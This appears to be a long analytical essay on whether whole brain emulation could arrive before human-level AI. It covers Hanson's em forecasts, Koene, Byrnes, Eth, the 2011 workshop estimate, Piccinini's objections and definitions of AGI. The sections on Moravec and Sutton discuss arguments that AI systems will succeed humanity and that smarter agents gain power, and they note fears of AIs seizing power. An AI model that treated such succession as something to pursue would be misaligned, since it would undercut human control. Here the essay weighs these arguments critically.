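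In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave at least a 5% chance, without assuming ems came first, that his analysis would usefully inform a future situation. By the late 2010s he had raised to 80% his estimate that the book would be a useful guide. He offered to bet at even odds that, at some point soon after ems became as cheap as an ordinary worker, more than a certain share of world income would go to pay for their work. He left the share and the deadline unspecified, as X and D, so the 80% is hard to test, but he said that even 10% of world income would keep the scenario relevant.

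The estimate assumes that no single team will discover how to build an AI that beats people and all other software at nearly everything. Hanson considered that scenario possible but "pretty crazy", since innovation in computer science had never been so concentrated. But gradual progress by many companies would also leave little for ems to do if AI became as good as human minds at every kind of work before ems arrived.

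### AI progress since then

In 2019, Hanson still thought AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. A few years later, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, his *When will computers be smarter than humans?* gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI of any kind, including emulations. He was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within thirty years. But by then he thought emulation was only "a bit more likely" than AI based on large language models to reach human level first, a much weaker claim than the centuries-long gap in the book.

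Hanson's linear extrapolation has failed badly in at least one field we can check. Henry Kautz told him in 2016 that language research had come 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, it would have reached about 15% by 2026. AI systems now hold conversations, write essays and program computers from written instructions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found in 2026 that they can often complete enormous software projects when the results are easy to check, though they are highly reliable only on much smaller ones. The change is just as clear when today's systems are compared with the demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference, a program that described short videos. Human judges thought 27% of its sentences were true and 8% mentioned something important.

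Hanson discounted demonstrations of AI because impressive ones had drawn him from physics into the field in the 1980s, and he came to believe that similar ones had appeared every decade since 1950 without human-level AI being close. He preferred to track how much the world pays for AI compared with human workers, a share that had long been tiny and was rising very slowly. This is a sensible test, but the evidence from it has started to go against him. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts an explosion in AI revenue first in its list of evidence. The total is still small compared with the world's wages, and the same list includes AI's continuing struggles to run a business, so defenders of long forecasts still have some evidence. But the slow and steady progress that produced the estimate of two to four centuries has ended.

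Hanson (February 2026) writes in *AI is Acceleration* that we have learned little from recent events about AI's effects on society. He argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI might bring sooner. He still mentions ems, in brackets beside AIs, as workers whose numbers could grow fast enough to push wages down to what it costs to run them. He gives no new date for either and doesn't say which he now expects first.

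Ems could still come first if AI stalled for decades short of the human level. Otherwise that looks unlikely, since nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm. This doesn't affect the roadmap's argument, because people could be capable of emulating a brain without AI even if human-level AI arrived first.

### Emulation as a hedge

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop, starts from the possibility of a stall. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) uses a forecast from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner measured progress in tenfold increases in effective computing, which includes better algorithms as well as more and faster chips. He expected about five such increases in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, at its best, had produced one to one and a half per decade.

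Much of this growth can happen only once. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to building computing clusters worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that their budgets can't grow much faster than the economy. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI, but after that there is little left to gain from specialising. Aschenbrenner therefore thought AGI would probably come within the decade or else might take far longer, with slow progress after the early 2030s.

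Koene focuses on the second outcome, in which even a trillion-dollar cluster isn't enough. He argues that hiring human researchers will then be cheaper than continuing to scale up in the hope of artificial ones. Progress would depend on new ideas about how to build intelligent systems, and those might have to come from the brain. He favours whole brain emulation over neuroscience in general because he thinks the important ideas concern how different parts of the brain work together, which researchers would miss by studying any one part alone. He also wants models built from scans of particular pieces of tissue, so that researchers can follow a single thought through the circuit from start to finish instead of relying on correlations.

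This hedge would mainly produce a better design for AI. If emulation research supplied the missing ideas early, engineers could use them to build AGI and leave the emulation unfinished. Koene's argument therefore offers less to someone who wants to be uploaded than its title suggests. The argument also assumes that emulation research would find those ideas sooner than ordinary AI research would, but Aschenbrenner expected algorithms to keep improving after the boom, only more slowly.

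Koene thought it would be clear within a few years whether the scale-up had fallen short. So far it hasn't fallen short, and Redwood Research expected a substantial increase in training computation during 2026, with large returns. That makes a stall less likely than it looked in 2024, and brain emulation less valuable as a hedge against one. But Aschenbrenner expected the slowdown in the early 2030s, which are still several years away, and a funder who waited until then to start on brain emulation would have no alternative ready if AI progress did stall.

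## The view that brain research produces AI before it produces an upload

Koene wants brain research to supply ideas for AI in case the current approach stalls. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who spends much of his time on neuroscience, thinks this research would lead to human-level AI before it led to an upload. In his view, people who know enough about the brain to emulate one will already know enough to build human-level AI, and somebody will build it before the emulation is finished.

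On this view, emulating a brain requires researchers to find out how neurons process signals and how they change as an animal learns. This knowledge becomes useful long before anyone scans a whole brain, because a learning method taken from one part of the brain can run on a computer by itself. A company that wants better AI has good reason to try it, so brain-inspired AI arrives before the first upload.

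Few people dispute that the knowledge would be useful, and supporters of emulation count it as a benefit. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the uses of partial results, and Schons describes accurate brain models as a tool for studying how nature solves computing problems and using those solutions elsewhere.

The argument also assumes that AI builders need less of this knowledge than emulators do, which seems right. An engineer who can't work out what a brain circuit does can substitute an ordinary algorithm, since the result only has to think well, but someone copying a particular person can't fill gaps that way.

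If Byrnes's argument works, it supports the claim about timing without assuming that AI will help neuroscientists. But it shows at most that uploading has to wait for the knowledge that would let people build human-level AI. A society that had this knowledge and chose not to build such an AI could still produce an upload.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson would reject the starting point, since they think engineers can copy a brain's parts without learning how the whole works. Byrnes replied to this view in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He quotes Hanson's argument in *The Age of Em* that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be largely insulated from its other processes. If so, engineers could copy the signals and ignore the rest.

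Byrnes gives examples to show how hard it is to know which parts carry the signals. When a mother suckles her young, neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, release a burst of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. The neurons all fire together, although no synapses or electrical junctions link them. Researchers took another twenty years after the key experiments to explain how. In a computer model from 2008, the cells release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread to neighbouring cells, a process that a map of the synapses would not show.

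Byrnes says that reproducing only the function is easy, because a program can release a pulse every few minutes while the young are suckling. Building the same behaviour up from the properties of single cells took decades, even though the cells were unusually easy to study and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do.

Food poisoning is another example. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, but it doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in 2015. Within 15 to 30 minutes, a new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons of the cortex. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that assumed a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds could fail to make sense of its recordings from these cells.

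Byrnes admits that an upload wouldn't need to avoid bad food. He suspects that similar slow chemistry makes it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday, which would matter for an upload doing research. But he couldn't find the paper he half remembered on this, so extending the argument from taste to thinking is mostly a guess. In the oxytocin case, researchers did eventually build a working model from the cells up, so the case is better evidence that copying is slow than that it's impossible.

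Byrnes also questions the assumption that copying the brain is less work than understanding it. Copying would be easier if the brain had only a few kinds of component arranged into a huge number of different circuits, but he thinks the number of kinds of component may be similar to the number of circuits. The components include junctions in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the three sends signals out through its dendrites. He puts the number of circuits to understand at no more than hundreds or low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. This limit is loose because genes act in combination, but it makes understanding the brain look less hopeless than people often suppose.

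He finds some support in a podcast interview with Koene. Koene used to stress that researchers needed to know only the brain's underlying mechanisms to emulate it. He now calls this "a bit naïve", because it assumes that they have collected the right data and chosen the right model, which they can find out only by testing. To test a model of someone's hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, they need to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works before they can check whether the model matches that particular person.

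Byrnes takes this to mean that researchers will understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate a brain. That's a fair reading, but Koene didn't say in the passage that this understanding would be enough to build human-level AI. A scientist might know what a healthy hippocampus does well enough to spot a faulty model and still not know how to build a mind. Byrnes adds the claim that it would be enough, arguing that emulating a brain is far harder than building an AI that works in a similar way.

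Machine learning might make it possible to emulate a brain without understanding its neurons. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had worked on "Lo-Fi Uploading" at an emulation workshop, proposed filling a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors and training a neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. If this worked for people, it would undercut Byrnes's case that emulators must understand the brain first. But it would require excellent machine learning, so it gives little reason to expect an upload before human-level AI.

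### Three routes and how probes could reorder them

The order might also depend on which tools arrive first. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared three routes to human-level AI by the technologies they need. AI built from scratch needs computing hardware and AI research. Brain-inspired AI needs hardware and neuroscience, particularly an understanding of the brain's working principles. Emulation needs more hardware than brain-inspired AI because it simulates so much detail, and it depends more on knowing the brain's details than its principles. Eth thinks it also needs nanoscale probes, tiny devices that could record chemical and electrical activity inside a living brain.

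Eth's case for probes is that much of the brain's computing happens inside cells and at synapses. Electron microscopes can show these structures but can't record them working. MRI scanners can image a living brain but only coarsely, while electrodes that record from single cells can't cover a large circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to get the missing information from experiments on neurons in the laboratory. Eth doubts this would be enough, since cells in a dish can behave differently from cells in a brain.

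Builders of brain-inspired AI could also use the probes, but they could probably succeed without them. Probes would therefore help emulation most, brain-inspired AI somewhat less, and AI built from scratch least. Eth argues that this difference could let emulation arrive first even if probes sped up both brain-based routes, because the two are likely to finish close together.

Suppose, for example, that brain-inspired AI is due in 2060 and emulation in 2063, while AI built from scratch could arrive in either 2040 or 2080. Probes then bring brain-inspired AI forward by five years, to 2055, and emulation by ten, to 2053. If AI built from scratch arrives in 2080, emulation now comes first instead of brain-inspired AI. If it arrives in 2040, it comes first with or without the probes.

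The example depends on the three-year gap. If emulation were due in 2100, the same probes would only bring brain-inspired AI closer. Eth assumes that the gap is small because the two technologies have so much in common. Byrnes thinks it could become small if researchers had already mapped every connection in a human brain by the time they understood its algorithms. Even then, he thinks emulation could take years longer for several reasons. For example, the brain's algorithms might run best on a chip in a form that can't hold a person's existing memories without loss, or the scan might turn out to have left out something essential. If uploads did come first, he would expect them to be the only human-level machines for a couple of years at most.

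Eth cares about the order because he considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three. It would be as messy as a brain, so it would be hard to give it chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulated person might have. He credits Bostrom with ranking brain-inspired AI as the least safe, but Bostrom drew a different conclusion from the ranking. He thought it might be better to promote AI built from scratch, even for someone who considered emulation safer, because work on emulation also tends to advance brain-inspired AI.

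### The 85% estimate from 2011

People who expect brain-inspired AI to come before emulation sometimes put the chance at 85% and attribute the number to a 2011 workshop. The two-day workshop followed that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A short report on the workshop, published by the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued that brain-inspired AI would probably come first. The probabilities in the report were the participants' own judgements. The report called the exercise an expert elicitation and acknowledged that its design had many shortcomings.

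The 85% estimate is the opinion of a small group with a strong interest in AI risk, so its credibility depends on their reasons. One reader of the report objected that knowing how neurons work helps no more in building a brain-inspired AI than knowing how transistors work helps in building an ordinary one. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that engineers can look at a brain to see how neurons fit together. The second argument seems stronger, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

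The group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology. The deciding reason was that doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Opinion at an earlier workshop had been more favourable. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at the 2009 summit in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The two results are compatible, since emulation could be the safest outcome but still a bad goal if attempts to reach it usually produced something else.

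Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, report a third poll, with 35 responses collected at an Oxford conference in January 2011, on what form the first human-level AI would take. This poll is easy to confuse with the other two, but it was separate and isn't the source of the 85%.

### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Some critics have since used the workshop's worry to argue against emulation research. They think AI more capable than people would probably wipe out humanity, and that a faithful upload of a decent person might help prevent this. But they argue that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, because it would give AI companies useful pieces of the brain without producing an upload who could be trusted. They think most projects would end up in that range.

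A team would struggle to keep its work secret until the end, because the project would take a great many people and years of work, and staff move on. Even a team that copied the brain without studying it would be able to copy a piece of cortex. If the team left out the slow processes by which neurons learn, the critics reply, the result might act like a person for about 30 seconds but would form no lasting memories. The critics are also wary of using machine learning to fill gaps in the data. It's easier to train a system to be useful than to make it work as a human mind does, so the gaps would tend to be filled with something capable but not human.

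The critics accept that brain research has added little to AI so far, which is the obvious objection to their view. They say this is because brain research hasn't got very far, and they expect it to contribute more as an uploading project nears success. That may be true, but it means the record so far can't be used as evidence against them. They also point to Flourish, a company that they say has $500 million in funding and hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". This shows that somebody would try to use the knowledge, but not that it would work better than what AI companies already have.

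Byrnes mostly agrees with the critics but makes an exception for mapping the brain's connections. He argues that a map of the cortex would be of little use to an AI company because it mostly records what one brain has learned and gives only indirect clues about how that brain learns. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would help more with understanding human drives, such as those behind compassion, and he would like researchers to understand these drives before they understand the cortex. Others want to speed up emulation as a whole. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) considered whether a faster push could get human-derived software ready in time to reduce the danger from AI.

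How much harm or good this research does depends on when its results arrive. If companies build an AI in 2030, a partial emulation in 2045 can't make that AI arrive sooner.

### What language models change

Language models are a reason to take that possibility seriously. The basic idea of a neural network came from biology decades ago, but recent brain mapping has contributed very little to these models. In Eth's terms they belong to the route from scratch, which needs only hardware and AI research. Much of what looks human in them comes from text that people wrote, and nobody had to examine the writers' brains to get it.

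This weakens the claim that brain-inspired AI in particular will come first. If engineers can reach the human level without a theory of the cortex, they don't need to wait for neuroscientists to develop one. But the broader conclusion, that some kind of AI will arrive before an upload, is now easier to defend than when Byrnes or the 2011 workshop argued for it, and it no longer needs the argument from partial knowledge. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online explainer, reports that researchers tend to expect the first AGI to come from something other than emulation. That expectation doesn't depend on neuroscience being useful to AI companies.

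The argument would matter again if language models stopped short of the human level. Byrnes expected them to, and thought they might lack the kind of learning that the cortex does. AI has advanced a long way since he wrote that, with no sign so far of the plateau he predicted. If the plateau comes, companies may turn to the brain for ideas, as Koene hopes, and emulation projects would be one source.

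His doubts about copying don't depend on that forecast. If neurons do carry important signals in slow chemistry and in places that no wiring map shows, an upload will be hard to make whichever kind of AI comes first.

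## The view that AI systems, not uploaded people, would be the successors

Humanity could have successors that run on computers even if nobody is ever uploaded. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would be our offspring and would take over from us. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), now makes a similar argument. Neither argument depends on uploading, which some philosophers think will never work.

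### Moravec's artificial progeny

People inherit genes from their parents and culture from everyone around them. Culture changes much faster than genes, but so far it has needed people to carry it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they could pass culture on to later machines without people or their DNA. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he imagined the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought this could happen without people suffering. According to *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he suggested in his later book *Robot* how people could live comfortably in a fully automated economy.

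*Mind Children* opens by forecasting that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explained how he estimated the computing power they would need. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one result. That makes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and got 10¹³. This is a hundredth of the lowest figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ instructions per second in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty, and both reached it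 sooner.

His forecasts about robots were less accurate. He expected general-purpose robots by about 2000, and thought that people building machines that see and move would solve the hardest problems in AI fastest. Instead, AI systems learned to write and reason from text while robots still struggled with housework.

Moravec saw uploading as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines. He was disappointed by the prospect of living for aeons while ultra-intelligent machines explained their discoveries to us in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering wouldn't help enough, because neurons are slow, and that moving a brain into a robot body would leave its intelligence as limited as before. So he described an operation in which a robot surgeon replaces the brain one layer at a time while the patient is awake. The surgeon scans the top layer, writes a program that behaves like that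 tissue, and gives the patient a button that switches the program in and out. Once the patient is satisfied that the program makes no difference, the surgeon connects it permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

Moravec's surgeon is an advanced robot that thoroughly understands the brain's architecture, so machines must be very capable before the first upload. This supports the claim about timing and fits the practical reading, though Moravec doesn't say that people could never do the job themselves. He also didn't expect uploads to remain separate people for long. He expected them to copy themselves, merge memories and borrow one another's skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences and it hardly mattered which minds had started out as human.

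### Sutton's four premises

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four premises for this claim and repeated them that month in a keynote reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

His first premise is that no government or organisation speaks for humanity and that people don't agree on how the world should be run. This is true however capable AI is, and it matters because a united humanity could decide to stop building advanced AI. But an agreement among the few countries and companies able to build the most advanced systems might be enough to stop it, so the premise shows that succession would be hard to prevent, not that it's inevitable.

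Sutton's second premise, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, is where his argument depends on AI reaching human-level ability. Taken literally, the premise is about understanding intelligence, which may not be necessary for building it, since engineers already build language models that they only partly understand. But in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called fluent language only 20 to 25% of intelligence and said that a real mind has to keep learning from its own experience. He had earlier put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*.

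The third premise is that researchers will go beyond the human level and build superintelligence, and the fourth is that the most intelligent agents gain resources and power over time. Both depend on AI exceeding human ability. The fourth is the easiest to doubt, because the cleverest people don't run most countries, though the differences between people are small compared with the gap Sutton has in mind. In a 2023 debate with him, which Rifat described in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people have driven many species to extinction, and Sutton's premise requires only that power shift.

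Succession might not require superintelligence, in which case Sutton could drop his third premise. Machines that were as able as people, but much cheaper and easy to copy, could come to do most of the world's work, as ems do in Hanson's scenario.

Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the view that AI systems will replace us, because it allows for "augmented humans", and an upload with extra memory and speed would presumably be one. He predicts that something more intelligent than present-day people will hold power, but leaves open whether it will come from a human brain. When Sequoia's interviewers asked whether humans would become irrelevant, he said he didn't think that was true at all.

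### Whether such machines would be our descendants

Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified, and he favours pride. In his account, the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now entering an age of design. Living things replicate without understanding how their own intelligence works, whereas designers can understand and change what they make. By that standard, an upload would belong to the earlier age of replication, because the attraction of emulation is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it.

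Hanson gives reasons for the choice Sutton recommends. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he called AIs our artificial descendants and wanted them to be free to choose what they become. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that the descendants most worth supporting include those who inherit many of our features and are likely to spread. He wrote that AI systems already inherit nearly everything in our culture that they can. This claim is more plausible now than it was in 1988 because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

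He also argues that natural selection favours instincts for helping our descendants, even very strange descendants. On Memetics (2024), a blog about cultural evolution, objects that the argument works only because Hanson counts as "genes" anything in us that shapes our descendants' behaviour. AIs may inherit our ideas, but probably not our DNA. This is a good objection to the appeal to natural selection, but it doesn't affect Hanson's other reason, because people can care about the survival of a language or a science without any genetic interest in it.

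Another objection is that no AI descendant would remember having been one of us. That matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive by uploading, but our children don't remember being us either, and we still call them descendants. It would be more serious if the machines felt nothing, because they could then preserve our mathematics and music with nobody there to enjoy them.

Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, so kinship alone, without good values, is no reason to hand over power to AI. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his main argument that the succession is inevitable, because people must be able to refuse a change for it to be voluntary.

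Hanson replies to worries about AIs' values by saying that people are treating AIs as outsiders. As *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs his argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, steal and seize power, and to want a future with almost no value. Hanson denies both. These are claims about how AIs will behave, and calling AIs our children can't settle them, just as the fact that people write computer viruses is no reason to let the viruses spread.

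The idea of succession has been gaining supporters, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes, and some of them explicitly oppose any human suffering. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests a psychological reason for its appeal: AI risk is painful to think about, and less so if replacement seems heroic or inevitable. That might explain why people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

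### Three assumptions behind uploading

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks uploading won't happen. In "The Myth of Mind Uploading", a chapter in *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito, he says uploading requires three assumptions: that engineers can simulate a particular person's brain realistically, that the simulation would be conscious, and that the person would survive in it. He considers the first two implausible and the third false.

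His opponents are mostly functionalists, who think that a mind depends on what the parts of a brain do rather than what they are made of. Computational functionalists add that it depends on the brain's computation, which a suitable computer could also perform.

Piccinini requires a simulation to match the individual's way of thinking, emotions and character, and to develop as that person would. He lists eight obstacles. One is that freezing a brain destroys its activity, which the wiring doesn't fully determine. In crustaceans, the activity of a 30-neuron cluster that controls the stomach varies widely between animals even though the wiring is the same. Another obstacle is measurement error. A scan that was 99.99% accurate would still get ten million neurons and tens of billions of connections wrong. Researchers also don't know which details matter, models are simplified, and computers are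 finite. Because the brain is a nonlinear system, tiny errors at the start grow exponentially, so even an excellent simulation would soon drift from the original.

A functionalist can answer that this sets the bar too high. Living brains are noisy and lose cells, yet a random fluctuation that changes someone's thoughts for a day doesn't make them a different person. A simulation could also drift away from the original and still be recognisably the same character. Piccinini accepts that some of the variation in the crustacean cells makes little difference to what they do, but says that some of it matters. He adds that the brain isn't a digital computer. SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) grants this but argues that any device that took in information, processed and stored it, and controlled movement would still count as a computer.

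These replies deal with the drift better than with the ignorance. Computational functionalists may agree that the ignorance is a serious problem. In SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025), one of them estimates that the necessary understanding of the brain is several decades to centuries away. More capable AI might shorten that wait, but it couldn't make a chaotic system predictable.

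Piccinini sets out five theories of consciousness and concludes that a digital simulation of a brain could be conscious only under computational functionalism or a similar version of dualism. Even then, it would probably need hardware built like neural circuits. He knows of no good reason to accept computational functionalism, and suspects that many people confuse it with functionalism in general. He distinguishes processes that can run in any medium, such as computation, from those that can't, such as blending food. If consciousness depends partly on the brain's physical properties, a digital simulation would only describe it.

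Chalmers used a functionalist argument to defend the view that uploads could be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness were lost, it would have to either fade without the person noticing or vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, and both seem unlikely. Piccinini agrees that a brain made of true replacements would probably be conscious. But he thinks the replacements might need physical properties that digital devices lack, and nobody knows how to build replacements like that. The disagreement is hard to resolve because even an unconscious upload would insist that it was conscious.

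On survival, Piccinini relies on a principle he calls Survival Solitude. It holds that a mind survives a process only if the process cannot produce more than one survivor. A simulation fails this test because, like a photocopy, it could be made many times, even if the original is destroyed and only one copy is made. Gradual replacement passes because only one system contains what is left of the brain. Piccinini concedes that a person might survive it in principle, but he says that replacing one neuron per second would take more than 3,000 years. Moravec's operation is a borderline case because it is gradual but produces a program that anyone could copy afterwards.

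*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) proves a related result, that a rule based on a description must give two successors the same status if the description doesn't distinguish them. So if two identical uploads wake up, and only their minds count, either both continue the original person or neither does. Piccinini says neither does. Functionalists can say both do. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano comes close to this view in a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), where he calls an upload an "equally valid version" of the person. Functionalists can also follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters is the right kind of continuation, whether or not it is strictly the same person.

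They also object that Survival Solitude makes survival depend on copies nobody has made. If only one upload exists, it's odd that the mere possibility of a second should decide whether the first is me. But accepting functionalism doesn't settle the matter. Cappuccio (2017) argued in *Mind-upload* that the real difficulty is whether minds can still be told apart and counted once they are reduced to abstract patterns. Wang, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, presents a dilemma: an unconscious upload is pointless, while a conscious one has experiences that belong to "it" and not to "me".

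### If uploading is impossible

If nobody can ever be uploaded, the claim "no uploading before human-level AI" is only trivially true, because there will be no uploading at all. Human-level AI would then be a precondition only for AI successors, which have to reach the human level before they can pass it.

But this follows only if Piccinini is right about simulation. If he is wrong about simulation but right about survival, laboratories could still produce conscious copies with people's memories. Those copies would be descendants rather than survivors, but it would still be worth asking whether making them has to wait for AI. If he is right about consciousness, working emulations might still exist, but they would not be conscious. AI systems on ordinary digital computers would probably lack consciousness too, so his doubts about consciousness give no reason to prefer AI systems to emulations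 as successors.

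## How researchers define human-level intelligence

AI systems would have to reach human level before they could succeed us and, on the common view, before they could help upload us. Researchers disagree about where that level is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could replace human intelligence in any operation that needs it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001. Researchers have since defined it by conversation, paid work, learning and the separate mental abilities that psychologists test, so a machine could meet one definition and fall well short of another.

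### Conversation

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with something people could observe, which was whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. The judge can bring up any subject, so the machine can't prepare for a fixed list of questions.

The result of a Turing test depends heavily on the judge, and people are easy to fool. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, noted that language models already passed some versions of the test and concluded that passing isn't enough to show that a system is an AGI. An intelligent machine can also fail, for example by answering too fast or knowing too much. Other critics say the test focuses too much on language and ignores the physical world.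 Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, found it paradoxical that complaints about the test came with demands for even harder ones.

### Paid work

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 an "employment test" in which machines try to do the jobs people do for a living. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a machine would need a body to pass. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than two other tests for robots: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, an idea from Steve Wozniak, and earning a university degree by taking classes like any other student.

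OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes this to mean that a system must handle many kinds of work and must do so without a person directing every step. "Outperform" arguably adds a third requirement, because a system that only matched human workers wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

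People can measure economic value, but it leaves out abilities that may have no clear price. Morris and colleagues give the examples of artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. It's also uncertain whether OpenAI means to include physical work. The company closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggested to Morris and colleagues that it doesn't.

The charter's definition is also hard to apply because the set of valuable tasks changes. Once machines do a task cheaply, employers stop paying people much for it, and the workers move on to something else. A machine could take over most of the work of 2018 and still not do most of the work that people are paid for by the time it arrives. Anyone who uses the definition as a test needs to fix the list of jobs in advance and decide whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages.

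### Learning across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine, however unlike a person. They reduced a collection of informal definitions to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins were biased, an intelligent agent would notice and change its guess.

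Their formula adds up how well an agent does in every possible environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is always between 0 and 1.
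- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while a 30-bit description gives a weight of about one in a billion, so simple environments count for far more. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people who see 2, 4, 6 and 8 on an intelligence test are expected to answer 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie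 intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula ranks simple machines sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

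But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones do. Testers can only estimate the score, which they do by trying the agent in a sample of environments. Legg and Veness tried to turn the formula into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, the theoretical computer that runs the programs, though Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

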